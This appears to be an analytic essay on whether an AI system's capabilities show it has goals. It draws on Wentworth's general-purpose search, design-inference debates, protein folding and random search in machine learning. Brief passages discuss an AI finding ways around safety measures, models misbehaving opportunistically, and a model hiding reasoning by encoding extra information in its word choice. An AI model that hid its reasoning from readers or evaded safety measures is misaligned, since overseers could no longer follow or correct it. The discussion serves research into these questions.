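*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* lists several exceptions to the argument. In a maze that changes at random every time, there are few patterns to learn, so search may be the most efficient method that works. Evolution shapes the brain through the genome, which is tiny compared with the brain it helps to build, and this favours compact methods such as search. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every weight directly. So the human brain, the usual example of a search that produced another searcher, may be a poor guide to what training produces.

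### The case for general-purpose search

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks this argument is about the wrong kind of search. He defines *general-purpose search* as any method that can take any of a wide range of problems and return a plan that solves it. Trying one action after another is a very inefficient example. People working on a hard problem mostly break it into smaller problems, look for analogies and decide what they can ignore. When planning a route, for instance, you can ignore the roads and use straight-line distance to guess which towns are worth going through. That trick works on any map, and similar tricks work on problems that don't involve maps.

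Wentworth gives two main arguments. Some rules of thumb help with almost any problem, so it helps a network to learn them once and use them everywhere. Search is also recursive, because solving a problem produces smaller problems that the same method can solve. A network with this method can handle a new objective straight away, as the searching program does when the counters game changes.

Part of the disagreement in the discussion was about the meaning of the word "search". The reply to Wentworth was that someone who considers only a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching, and that a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option. Some standard methods for solving sets of equations reach the answer without trying any others, and it would be odd to call them search. Wentworth answered that the argument about trained systems depends on whether they can solve problems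 in general.

He seems to be right on that point. To judge whether an AI could find an unexpected way around a safety measure, we should ask whether it can solve unfamiliar problems, even if it considers few options. But a general problem-solver still needs someone or something to give it a problem. If Wentworth's kind of search developed inside a network, that would support premise 5, but Christiano could still ask whether the network or the user supplied the target.

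A critic of the compute argument asked what an algorithm as capable as a human being would look like if it did no search. One reply was that people may owe their success less to individual thinking than to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge over generations. Another was that AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, plays well but probably doesn't consider many actions before choosing one. Both replies are partly convincing, but somebody had to discover each piece of knowledge before others could copy it, and AlphaStar plays only one game with fixed rules. The compute argument is most convincing for familiar kinds of task and a single pass through a network, and much less convincing for original research, where the relevant patterns may not yet exist in any training data.

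### Language models as lookup tables

The economist Tom Cunningham (2026) applies a version of this view to large language models in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*. In his theory, a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. Models have seen far more than any person has, but they are worse at generalising from it, so a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. A good chess player will play a little worse if the rules change slightly, but Cunningham expects a typical model to play much worse, because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

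A model can still do a rare task if it can break the task into common ones. Probably very few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is ordinary. Cunningham also uses this to explain why models have trouble with long tasks. Suppose 2% of the parts of any task are too rare for the model. A ten-part task then has an 82% chance of containing none of these parts, while a hundred-part task has a 13% chance.

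Soares explained the same weakness by saying that the models didn't want anything. The two explanations differ on what improvement would mean. If Cunningham is right, a developer could improve a model's performance on long tasks by filling gaps in its training data, and the improvement wouldn't be evidence that the model had become more persistent. One way to test the explanations would be to give a model a very long task made entirely of common parts, with obstacles that require changes of plan. Cunningham's theory predicts that the model will succeed as long as those changes are also common.

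Deciding what counts as "similar enough" is difficult. The olympiad problems that models solved in 2025 were new, but they resembled older ones. If you call a task similar whenever a model succeeds at it, no result could count against the theory, so testers would have to choose a measure of similarity before running the test. The exception for tasks with common parts is also large, because working out how to divide an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces is much of what Wentworth means by general-purpose search.

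A literal table is impossible for language, as for chess, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses such a table. The machine, now known as "Blockhead", seems intelligent only because it has stored a reply to everything. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares sceptical accounts of language models to Blockhead and argues that studies of models' internal computations have made these accounts untenable.

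In 2026 some AI safety researchers discussed a version of this view that avoids this objection. They suggest that a model is more like a table of *circuits*, small pieces of calculation that share the same weights, than a table of answers. Each circuit is shallow, because a single pass has only about a hundred layers. Given some text, the model selects circuits by fairly obvious features of the problem and combines their results. The difficult part, finding circuits that are useful and fit together, happened during training.

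If this is right, an agent built on such a model would try one standard approach after another and make little use of the details of each failure. It would misbehave when an opportunity came up, not as part of a longer scheme. Some people who hold this view say these predictions match what they see. They also draw the hopeful conclusion that developers could make a model safe by weakening its bad circuits one at a time.

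That conclusion doesn't follow easily, because harmless parts can do harm in combination, just as people can plan although their individual neurons can't. A network can also hold only a limited number of circuits. *Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the amount of computation it can do grows only with the square of the width, so doubling the width allows about four times as much. With so little room, a network can't have a special circuit for every situation and must reuse circuits in new combinations. It resembles a table less as it becomes able to combine them more freely.

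### Chaining shallow steps into a search

The depth limit described so far applies to a single pass. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token is added to the input for the next pass. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can compute through as many as a million layers in sequence. That is enough to propose an idea, find a fault in it and go back to try another, even if no single pass could do all three.

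One reply is that too little information carries over between passes to keep track of a half-finished search, since choosing one of 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits. But in later passes, each layer can also use many of the internal results that earlier layers calculated for previous tokens. The written text can also hold intermediate steps, just as people do long calculations on paper because they can keep only a few things in mind at once.

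Developers can also remove the fixed depth. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe a language model that runs its internal results through the same block of layers repeatedly, for as many rounds as the user allows, before it produces a token. Such a model can spend longer on a hard problem without writing anything down. The compute argument has much less force here because it assumed a fixed budget for each pass.

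So a system whose single passes are mostly reflexes may still search when it has time to reason. You could test for this by inventing a game whose solution isn't in the training data and having a model play it twice, once answering immediately and once after written reasoning. If the model plays badly the first time and well the second, the extra skill came from work it did while running, and premise 5 holds for that part of its success. Usually the reasoning would also show what the model was trying to achieve. However, Millidge points out that a model might learn to encode extra information in its choice of words, and then a reader couldn't follow the search even though it passed through the text.

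## Whether ruling out chance is enough to infer a goal

Having a model play an unfamiliar game with and without written reasoning tests two explanations of its success against each other. A high score in bits shows only that luck fits the evidence very badly, not what to believe instead. Philosophers know this problem from the *design argument*, which infers the existence of God from the intricacy of living things. William Paley, one of its classic defenders, pointed out that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker. The argument from capabilities to goals has the same form, with a system's success in place of the watch and a goal in place of the watchmaker.

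### Dembski's design inference

William Dembski, a mathematician, is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. His 1998 book *The Design Inference* turned the design argument into a procedure with three possible verdicts: regularity, chance and design. If an event was very probable, you attribute it to a regularity, such as a law of nature. Otherwise you consider chance. If the event would be improbable enough by chance and also fits a suitable pattern, you reject chance and conclude by elimination that it was designed.

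The pattern matters because improbable things happen all the time. Dembski's *Specified Complexity Made Simple* gives the example of ten people comparing birthdays. Any exact list of dates has about one chance in 4 × 10^25, but nobody looks for a special explanation unless the list is something like ten birthdays on 1 January. That list is as probable as any other, but it has a very short description.

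Dembski (2005), in *Specification*, puts improbability and description into one formula. For a pattern T and a chance hypothesis H,

χ = −log2[10^120 × φ(T) × P(T | H)].

P(T | H) is the probability that chance produces something that fits the pattern T, and φ(T) is the number of patterns that are no harder to describe than T. The factor 10^120 is an upper limit on the number of elementary operations the observable universe could have performed so far, so it allows generously for the opportunities chance has had. If χ is greater than 1, Dembski rejects H. Without 10^120 and φ(T), the formula would be Yudkowsky's formula for optimisation power. φ(T) serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's condition that talk of goals should make the whole message shorter.

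An event needs about 400 bits of improbability to pass this test, so the 66 bits of the twenty-dial lock fall far short. Dembski also has a version that counts only the opportunities available in the case at hand. A thief who makes one guess a second for eight hours gets 28,800 guesses, which takes only about 15 bits off the 66.

Dembski's main biological example is the flagellum, a whip-like propeller that some bacteria use to swim. He estimates φ(T) at 10^20, so to rule out chance, P(T | H) would have to be below about 10^-140. Dembski counts natural selection and all other material processes as "chance", so he needs the probability that evolution would produce a flagellum, not the probability that its parts came together at random. He concedes that the precise calculation "has yet to be done", though he thinks early estimates favour him.

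Anyone who infers a goal from an AI system's ability to write proofs needs to know how often training would produce a network that writes proofs without having a goal. Nobody knows how to calculate that. It's easy to calculate how rarely random keystrokes would produce a proof, but that figure only helps rule out chance.

### What the rival hypothesis predicts

In *How Not to Detect Design*, a 1999 review of Dembski's book, the philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober object that his procedure uses the probability of the evidence given chance but never its probability given design. They compare hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first, however improbable it is on the second.

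Both sides discuss Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey Democrat whose job was to decide which party came first on the ballot, a position that wins votes. He said he drew lots, but Democrats came first in 40 of 41 elections. Suppose a cheat would put his own party first 95% of the time, making occasional exceptions to look fair. The actual sequence would then have a probability of 0.95^40 × 0.05, or about 0.0064. With fair draws, its probability is 2^-41, or about one in 2.2 trillion. The sequence is therefore about 14 billion times more probable under this kind of cheating than under fair draws.

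A low probability isn't enough to reject a hypothesis, as another of their examples shows. Someone has filled a large urn from one of two buckets, and you know that 10% of the balls in one bucket were green and 1% in the other. You draw ten balls and seven are green. The probability of this is about nine in a million for the 10% bucket and about one in a trillion for the 1% bucket. A rule that rejected any hypothesis under which the draw had a probability below one in 10,000 would reject both, although one of them must be true. The sensible conclusion is that the balls came from the 10% bucket, because the draw is about 7.5 million times more probable if they did.

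Dembski replies in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus, that you can reject the hypothesis that the moon is made of cheese without suggesting another material, and he asks why we can't reject chance in the same way. In *Specification* he adds that unknown chance processes are no reason to doubt design. He also argues that if we had to know something about a designer before inferring design, we could never recognise technology far beyond our own.

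Dembski has a point that we can reject chance without having a better explanation. At odds of one in 10^20, hardly anyone would go on believing in blind guessing. But rejecting one explanation doesn't establish any particular replacement. His last step infers design, which works only if his list of alternatives is complete, and he can't show that it is. Fitelson and colleagues point out that Paley didn't need a complete list, because he compared a watchmaker with one specific alternative, random physical processes.

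"Design" in Dembski's sense also doesn't correspond exactly to intention. Caputo might have tossed a coin, innocently spun a roulette wheel on which every number but one stood for the Democrats, or deliberately favoured his party. Dembski classes these as chance, regularity and design respectively, although in each case an intelligent person chose what to do.

### Three explanations of an open lock

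Suppose you find the twenty-dial lock open in the morning, and consider three explanations:

- Someone set the dials blindly. A single guess opens the lock with a probability of 10^-20.
- A mindless process spun each dial and left it alone once it clicked. The probability that the lock would be open by morning is close to 1.
- A planner wanted the lock open and had the means to open it. The probability is again close to 1.

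Suppose that before seeing the open lock, you gave blind guessing a probability of 90%, and a planner and a mindless process 5% each. Afterwards, the probability of blind guessing is practically zero, and the other two are at 50% each. The open lock is therefore evidence for a planner, but it is equally strong evidence for the mindless process. If the mindless process had been four times as probable as the planner at the start, it would still be four times as probable now. Similarly, an AI system's success can make it more probable that the system has a goal without favouring that explanation over others that made the success equally likely.

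To tell the planner from the mindless process, you need a result that is more likely with one than the other, and adding an obstacle can produce one. If you pack the lock with grease so that it no longer clicks, the mindless process can only guess blindly, and a whole night of guessing has only about a 3 × 10^-16 chance of success. A planner might search the owner's desk for the combination. If that would work one time in ten, finding the lock open favours the planner by more than 10^14 to one. Finding it shut favours the mindless process by only ten to nine, because a planner would usually fail too. Success against a new obstacle can therefore be very strong evidence of a goal, but failure may only show a lack of means.

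You could also change the target by resetting the combination after ten dials have clicked. The mindless process would leave those ten where they are, and the lock would stay shut. A planner who found that the handle wouldn't move would go back to the first dial. But a slightly better mindless process, which spins every dial again whenever the handle sticks, would also pass. Each test can therefore rule out only the mechanisms that would fail it.

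A record of the attempts would help in some cases. If it showed all twenty digits entered correctly on the first try, you could infer that whoever or whatever opened the lock already had the combination. If the dials were set correctly one after another, with a few wrong digits before each click, you could rule out blind guessing, but a planner who listened for clicks would leave the same record as the mindless process.

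### Doing at least this well, or exactly this well

There is also a statistical objection to using optimisation power as evidence. The measure is based on the probability of doing *at least as well* as the outcome achieved, much like a *p-value*, which is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The commenter who wanted Yudkowsky to use the probability of the exact result thought his measure repeated the fallacy behind p-values.

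The commenter imagined a world in which every optimiser exerts at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result there is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. This would still be true if optimisers scored below 100 bits once in a million times. Chance scores between 10 and 11 bits once in 2,048 times, so a result in that range would be at least 488 times as likely under chance as under an optimiser.

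Suppose, for example, that you suspect a student of having stolen the answers to 200 true-or-false questions, and the student gets 122 right. Fewer than one guesser in 800 would do that well, so the result looks suspicious if guessing is the only alternative you consider. But someone who had the answers and used them would have got nearly all 200 right, so the result is good evidence against that kind of cheating. It fits best with a third explanation, that the student knows a little about the subject.

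The commenter accepted that the measure works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose its score is equally likely to fall in any one-bit interval from 0 to 200. A score between 10 and 11 bits then favours an optimiser over chance by about ten to one, and a score between 20 and 21 bits by about 10,000 to one. More bits are stronger evidence, but much weaker than the odds against reaching 10 or 20 bits by chance, which are about 1,000 to one and a million to one.

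Dembski defends the use of such ranges. His Metanexus article argues that the relevant event in the Caputo case is Democrats coming first *at least* 40 times, which has about one chance in 50 billion with fair draws. He says that Sober's side also needs this event but can't explain where it comes from. But Sober's side doesn't need it, because the ratio of 14 billion to one above came from the exact sequence. Using the range can also mislead. A cheat who always put Democrats first would be certain to do so at least 40 times, so Dembski's event favours this cheat over fair draws by 50 billion to one, even though the one year in which Republicans came first proves that there was no such cheat.

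Dembski is right that something must stop people from choosing a hypothesis to fit the data. Someone could claim, for example, that Caputo wanted the exact sequence that occurred, and if that were true, the sequence would have had a probability of 1. Sober's likelihood ratio would favour this claim over ordinary cheating, so you also have to consider how plausible it was before you saw the data. Yudkowsky does this when he gives complicated goals very low starting probabilities.

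### How a protein finds its shape

Protein folding can produce a hugely improbable outcome without a goal. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to work properly. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, consider a chain of 101 amino acids with 100 bonds between them. If each bond can take three positions, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Even at 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10^27 years. Real proteins fold in seconds or less. If every shape were equally likely under the baseline, finding the right one would score about 158 bits.

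The biologist Cyrus Levinthal, who posed the paradox in 1969, didn't believe that proteins search at random. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, a 2023 review, he thought they fold quickly because interactions between neighbouring parts of the chain greatly reduce the number of shapes to search. But Karplus (1997) reports that many people took the random search literally. This idea became known as the "golf course" model, in which the landscape is flat and the chain has to find a single hole by chance.

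Zwanzig and colleagues calculate what happens if the ground slopes slightly. In their model each bond is either correct or incorrect and switches between the two at random, independently of all the others. The only bias is a small energy penalty U for being incorrect. If a bond can be incorrect in two ways, the ratio of incorrect to correct bonds settles at

K = 2e^(−U/kT),

where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. For a chain of N bonds, the average time to reach the right shape is roughly

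(1 + K)^N / (N k₀),

where k₀ is the rate at which a correct bond becomes incorrect. With no penalty, K is 2, each bond is correct a third of the time, and the numerator is 3^100. With a penalty of 2kT, K is about 0.27 and each bond is correct about 79% of the time. This small change at each bond brings the numerator down from 5 × 10^47 to about 2.5 × 10^10. At the switching rates that Zwanzig and colleagues assume, the chain then folds in about one second.

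The process is even less purposeful than the one that opens the lock, because correct bonds aren't held in place and keep coming undone. A nearly finished chain may drift a long way back before it reaches the right shape. Nothing in the model represents that shape or measures how close the chain is to it. The model leaves out most of what happens in a real protein, as Zwanzig and colleagues acknowledge, but Rose, in *Protein folding*, considers it a satisfactory answer to the paradox.

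Random search can still be one stage of the process. *Protein Structure Prediction* describes a simulation of a chain of 27 beads that first collapsed quickly into a loose ball. The chain then searched slowly and at random until it reached a shape from which it folded quickly. The random stage could succeed because the collapse had already excluded most of the possible shapes.

Folding also comes close to wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense. In the model, the time taken hardly depends on the starting shape, and the chain reaches the same result even though thermal motion keeps undoing its progress. But it can't deal with different kinds of obstacle. If the penalty drops from 2kT to 1kT, the formula gives an average time of nearly 400,000 years, and the chain has no other method to try. You could say that the chain very slightly wants to fold, as Soares says chess programs very slightly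 want to win. But this kind of wanting gives no reason to expect the chain to find a new way round a new problem.

### The charge of arguing like a creationist

Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization* that when he explains optimisation to a general audience, someone usually says that creationists argue the same way. Creationists say that a working rabbit would be astonishingly unlikely to fall out of a shaken box of atoms. Yudkowsky agrees, but says their mistake is to leave out natural selection, which produced rabbits over billions of years by keeping chance improvements. He infers only an optimisation process, which may or may not be a mind.

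The charge came up again when he returned to his example of alien machinery, this time with finely meshed gears, and claimed that he could recognise an intelligence behind it. One reader warned that he was close to restating the watchmaker argument. Another answered that the argument was right that living things are highly optimised, and went wrong only in concluding that God was responsible. A third pointed out that evolution has produced gears, electricity generators and conductors. This is a good objection to the claim about the alien machine, because even such parts are evidence of optimisation and not necessarily of intelligence.

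Yudkowsky's discussion of the machine partly meets Sober's demand that a hypothesis should predict something. He argues that if the aliens' goals stay much the same over time, whatever those goals are, they will have a use for hard materials that keep their shape and for gears that carry force from where it is generated to where it is needed. Aliens whose goals changed at random from moment to moment would have no use for a lasting machine. However, selection for survival also favours durable parts, so these predictions don't distinguish a mind from evolution.

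Background knowledge matters too. One reader gave the example of a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, with twelve identical faces. The shape would be strong evidence that someone had made it deliberately, but only to a person who knew that salt naturally forms cubes. This counts against Dembski's view that a pattern can reveal design even if we know nothing about how the object arose. Similarly, to judge whether an AI system's behaviour reveals a goal, we would need to know what behaviour training tends to produce in systems that don't have one.

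Advocates of design also have an answer to the appeal to natural selection. In Mind Matters' *Can Wholly Random Processes Produce Information?*, the engineer Robert Marks says that computer simulations of evolution succeed only because programmers specify what counts as fitter. He and his colleagues measure this help in bits of *active information*. With the lock, the clicks raise the probability of success within 200 tries from 2 × 10^-18 to 1, which is about 59 bits. Marks concludes that evolution can't work without guidance. But in a folding protein, the energy penalty directs the search without a programmer supplying a score.

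Marks's point describes AI training better, where developers do choose the score and the data. Some of the bits in a network's success therefore come from their choices. The goal behind those choices is the developers', and the network may or may not have a goal of its own.

### Counting possible minds

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of making the creationists' mistake when they argue that an AI is very unlikely to want what people want. Yudkowsky has supported that claim by appealing to the number of possible minds. If a million bits can specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possibilities, and almost any goal you can think of belongs to at least one of them. Gyges answers that developers start from human data and existing systems rather than picking minds at random. Evolution can similarly make the protein that detects green light by modifying the one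 for red, which is about 96% the same.

The charge is fair to any argument that relies on the count alone. We can use a count to rule out a random draw, but not to predict what a directed process will produce. The argument from capabilities depends on training not being a random draw, since a random network can do almost nothing. It would be inconsistent to say that training is directed when explaining a network's abilities, and then treat the network's goals as if they were picked at random.

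Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without relying on counting, that several motives could earn the same reward, as with the AI that paints a barn red. But influences other than reward, such as the human writing a model learns from, may make some of those motives much more likely than others. Gyges expects these influences to help a great deal, though he accepts that careless developers could build something disastrous.

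### What the answer concedes about AI

Yudkowsky's reply to the creationism charge protects his inference by weakening its conclusion to the claim that some optimisation process was at work. Someone who finds an alien machine learns something from that conclusion, but someone who tests a neural network already knew it, because the network's developers ran the training. If the improbability of the network's success shows only that some optimisation process was responsible, it doesn't show that the network itself has a goal. The makers of the alien cables presumably had goals, but nobody infers from this that the cables have goals too.

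To infer that a trained network has a goal, we need a success that would be improbable *even after training* if the network had no goal. Suppose a network solves a kind of problem that was absent from its training. You might estimate that a network with a goal and an inner search would succeed half the time, and that a network that only applies learned responses would succeed one time in fifty. The success then favours the goal by 25 to one, however unlikely random typing would be to produce the same solution.

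The estimate of one in fifty is the difficult part, and people have underestimated learned responses before, as they did with chess.

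## How far random search gets in machine learning

The argument from capabilities to goals assumes that a random process would almost never match a capable system's results. This is true of random keystrokes, but researchers have found working small networks by drawing all their weights at random, improved large ones by adding random noise to their weights, and beaten a mathematical record by having a language model make 25,600 independent attempts. Whether these results count against the assumption depends on what was random in each case.

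### What blind draws can buy

Finding a k-bit target takes about 2^k random draws on average. A computer that checked a billion candidates a second would take about a year to find a 55-bit target, and a billion such computers could find a target only 30 bits longer in the same time.

Often there is no fixed target, and you keep the best of N candidates. If their quality is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Suppose men's heights are normally distributed, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. The tallest of 1,000 men would be about 198 cm, and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. Measuring a billion would add only another 9 cm, and you would have to measure about 10^71 men to find one three metres tall. Random search gets further when the quality has more extreme outliers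 than a normal distribution would produce.

Random search gets further when it keeps partial successes, as it did with the lock. Suppose you split 1,000 draws into ten rounds of 100, with each round made up of random variations on the previous winner. If every round has the same spread, each gains about 2.5 standard deviations, so ten rounds gain about 25, compared with 3.2 for 1,000 independent draws. This optimistically assumes that the room for improvement never shrinks, but the difference is large.

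Random changes are especially wasteful when there are many things to change. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the gradient and a random direction in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.00003 for a network with a billion weights. Half of all random steps go downhill, but on an even slope a typical one descends only about a thirty-thousandth as far as an equally long step along the gradient. Trying a million random directions and keeping the best raises the cosine to only about 0.00015. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

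### Networks with random weights

Drawing weights at random can still work if the task is small enough. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called guess and check, which draws every weight at random, checks whether the network gets all the training examples right, and starts again if it doesn't. The network had more than 10,000 weights and had to distinguish two kinds of image, such as two handwritten digits, from 2 to 32 training examples. Networks found this way did about as well on 10,000 new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

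This is surprising because a network of that size can get every training example right and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues explain the result with the *volume hypothesis*. They suggest that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up much more volume than those that don't, so a random draw will probably find one of them.

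Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with a similar training loss, a finer measure of error than the number of mistakes. Most of the random networks had relatively high losses, and without this matching gradient descent would have done much better. Random search also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network's answer to each image were an independent coin toss, getting 32 examples right would take about 4.3 billion draws, and 1,000 examples about 10^301. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to directed searches, which build on earlier improvements.

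Later theory gives the volume hypothesis partial support. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a 2025 paper, proves for a simplified kind of network that guess and check generalises worse as the network gets wider but better as it gets deeper. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. Suppose it has width W and depth D, and a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the same data. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its error rate on new cases is very probably no more than about

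wdWD / n.

If the large network is 1,000 units wide (W) and 10 layers deep (D), and the small one is 10 units wide (w) and 3 layers deep (d), the bound wdWD is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The bound is low because a small network can be placed inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. With enough data, these good solutions far outnumber the bad ones that also fit the data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge, because they assume you can already draw from the networks that fit the data.

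So gradient descent may owe some of its success on new data to the structure of neural networks, but it still has to find weights that fit the training data. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied how hard this would be by random sampling for Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that weights drawn from the model's starting distribution would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model. That is roughly the chance of picking one particular atom from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row, and it corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 for every weight.

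This estimate overstates the difficulty of getting a model merely *as good as* Pythia, because it counts only near-copies in one region around the trained weights. It leaves out, for example, versions of the same network with the neurons in a different order, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has only about 10^2,568 orderings, which makes little difference to a number with 360 million zeros. The method also tends to underestimate the size of the region, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much. Even if the exponent were a thousand times smaller, the odds would be one in 10^360,000.

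### Random changes to a trained network

Random search has much better odds when it starts from a model that is already well trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made as many as 5,000 copies of a pretrained language model, each with a small random change to all its weights. They scored each copy on some examples of a task, kept the best 50 and let them vote on new questions. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of computation in training. The comparison somewhat favoured the random changes, because the models trained by reinforcement learning answered each question only once, without a vote.

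Gan and Isola describe the region around a large model's weights as a "thicket" of specialists, in which a change that helps with one task often harms another. The share of random changes that help grows with the size of the model. The method did nothing for a model with 0.1 billion weights, and untrained networks stayed close to zero at every size. Training had produced nearly all of the model's ability before the random search began. Keeping the best of 5,000 copies supplies only about 12 bits, compared with an estimated 1.2 billion bits for the much smaller Pythia model.

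Some of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, one model's 50 altered copies scored 86.7%. Of this, 19 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

The specialists may not be necessary. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then left the weights unchanged and added random noise to the scores a model uses to pick its next token. Each version of the model kept the same noise throughout, so it had a fixed, arbitrary preference for some tokens over others. With the same selection and voting, this raised one model's score on a set of harder maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Randomly perturbing the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of versions and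 80.7% with five times as many. A vote over fifty ordinary attempts, with no selection, reached 77.7%.

Voting works when right answers agree and wrong answers differ, so the gain may come largely from a model that was already often right. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful specialists near the trained weights, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence that they exist. In that study, random changes to the weights produced improved versions on GSM8K for 12 of 18 models. Improved versions were more common for behaviours that appear across a wide region of weights, and none were found for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions.

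Gan and Isola's follow-up, *Iterative RandOpt* (2026), turns the guessing into a directed search. After each round, they train a single model on the written reasoning of the best altered copies, then make new random changes to that model. Four rounds brought a 7-billion-weight model to 92.9% on GSM8K.

### Asking the same model many times

A simpler kind of random search is to ask a language model the same question repeatedly. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the answers vary. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

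pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, and 5,000 attempts more than 99% of the time. Picking tokens uniformly at random would almost never produce a correct solution. Repeated attempts are worth making only because training has already made the model so much more likely to succeed.

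Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers clearly makes models more accurate, but researchers dispute whether it adds abilities or makes models use their existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

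An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and only 50% for the trained model.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it had solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one correct derivation. They did find that models gained new abilities from *distillation*, training on a stronger model's written reasoning.

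Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning might get stuck. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program calculates

A = (r − r̄) / σ

for each attempt, where r is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the spread. A positive A makes that attempt more likely in future and a negative A makes it less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so A is zero throughout (in practice a tiny constant prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from the problem. With p = 0.001 and eight attempts, this happens more than 99% of the time.

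Their remedy is to show the model a few teacher-written solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of what it can solve, before reinforcement learning continues. This raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, since the help came from outside the model.

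How often base models really overtake trained ones is less certain. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight length limit cuts off more of them, which can create or hide a crossover. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) corrects for this with a generous limit and tests models on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion weights still showed small crossovers, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-weight model raised its single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. So the narrowing is real in some models, but it isn't universal.

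It is also hard to separate new abilities from more reliable old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving small steps that a model can then combine. Suppose a problem has 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a trillion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem in about 13% of attempts, which is in practice a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

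Rewards for partial progress can have a similar effect, since they act like the clicks of the faulty lock. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced one behaviour only about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success didn't help, but more detailed rewards raised the figure to nearly 50%. This shows that feedback can reinforce a rare behaviour, but it doesn't show that feedback can create a new one, because at a rate of 0.5% the base model would already have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites a proof that a family of these methods can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

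Training does more than make the model's likeliest answers likelier. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a base model wrote most of each solution, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' preferences differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Sampling that only exaggerated the base model's own preferences didn't reliably do the same. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to choose differently at a few important points, while nearly everything else came from the base model.

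### Sampling, evolution and further training

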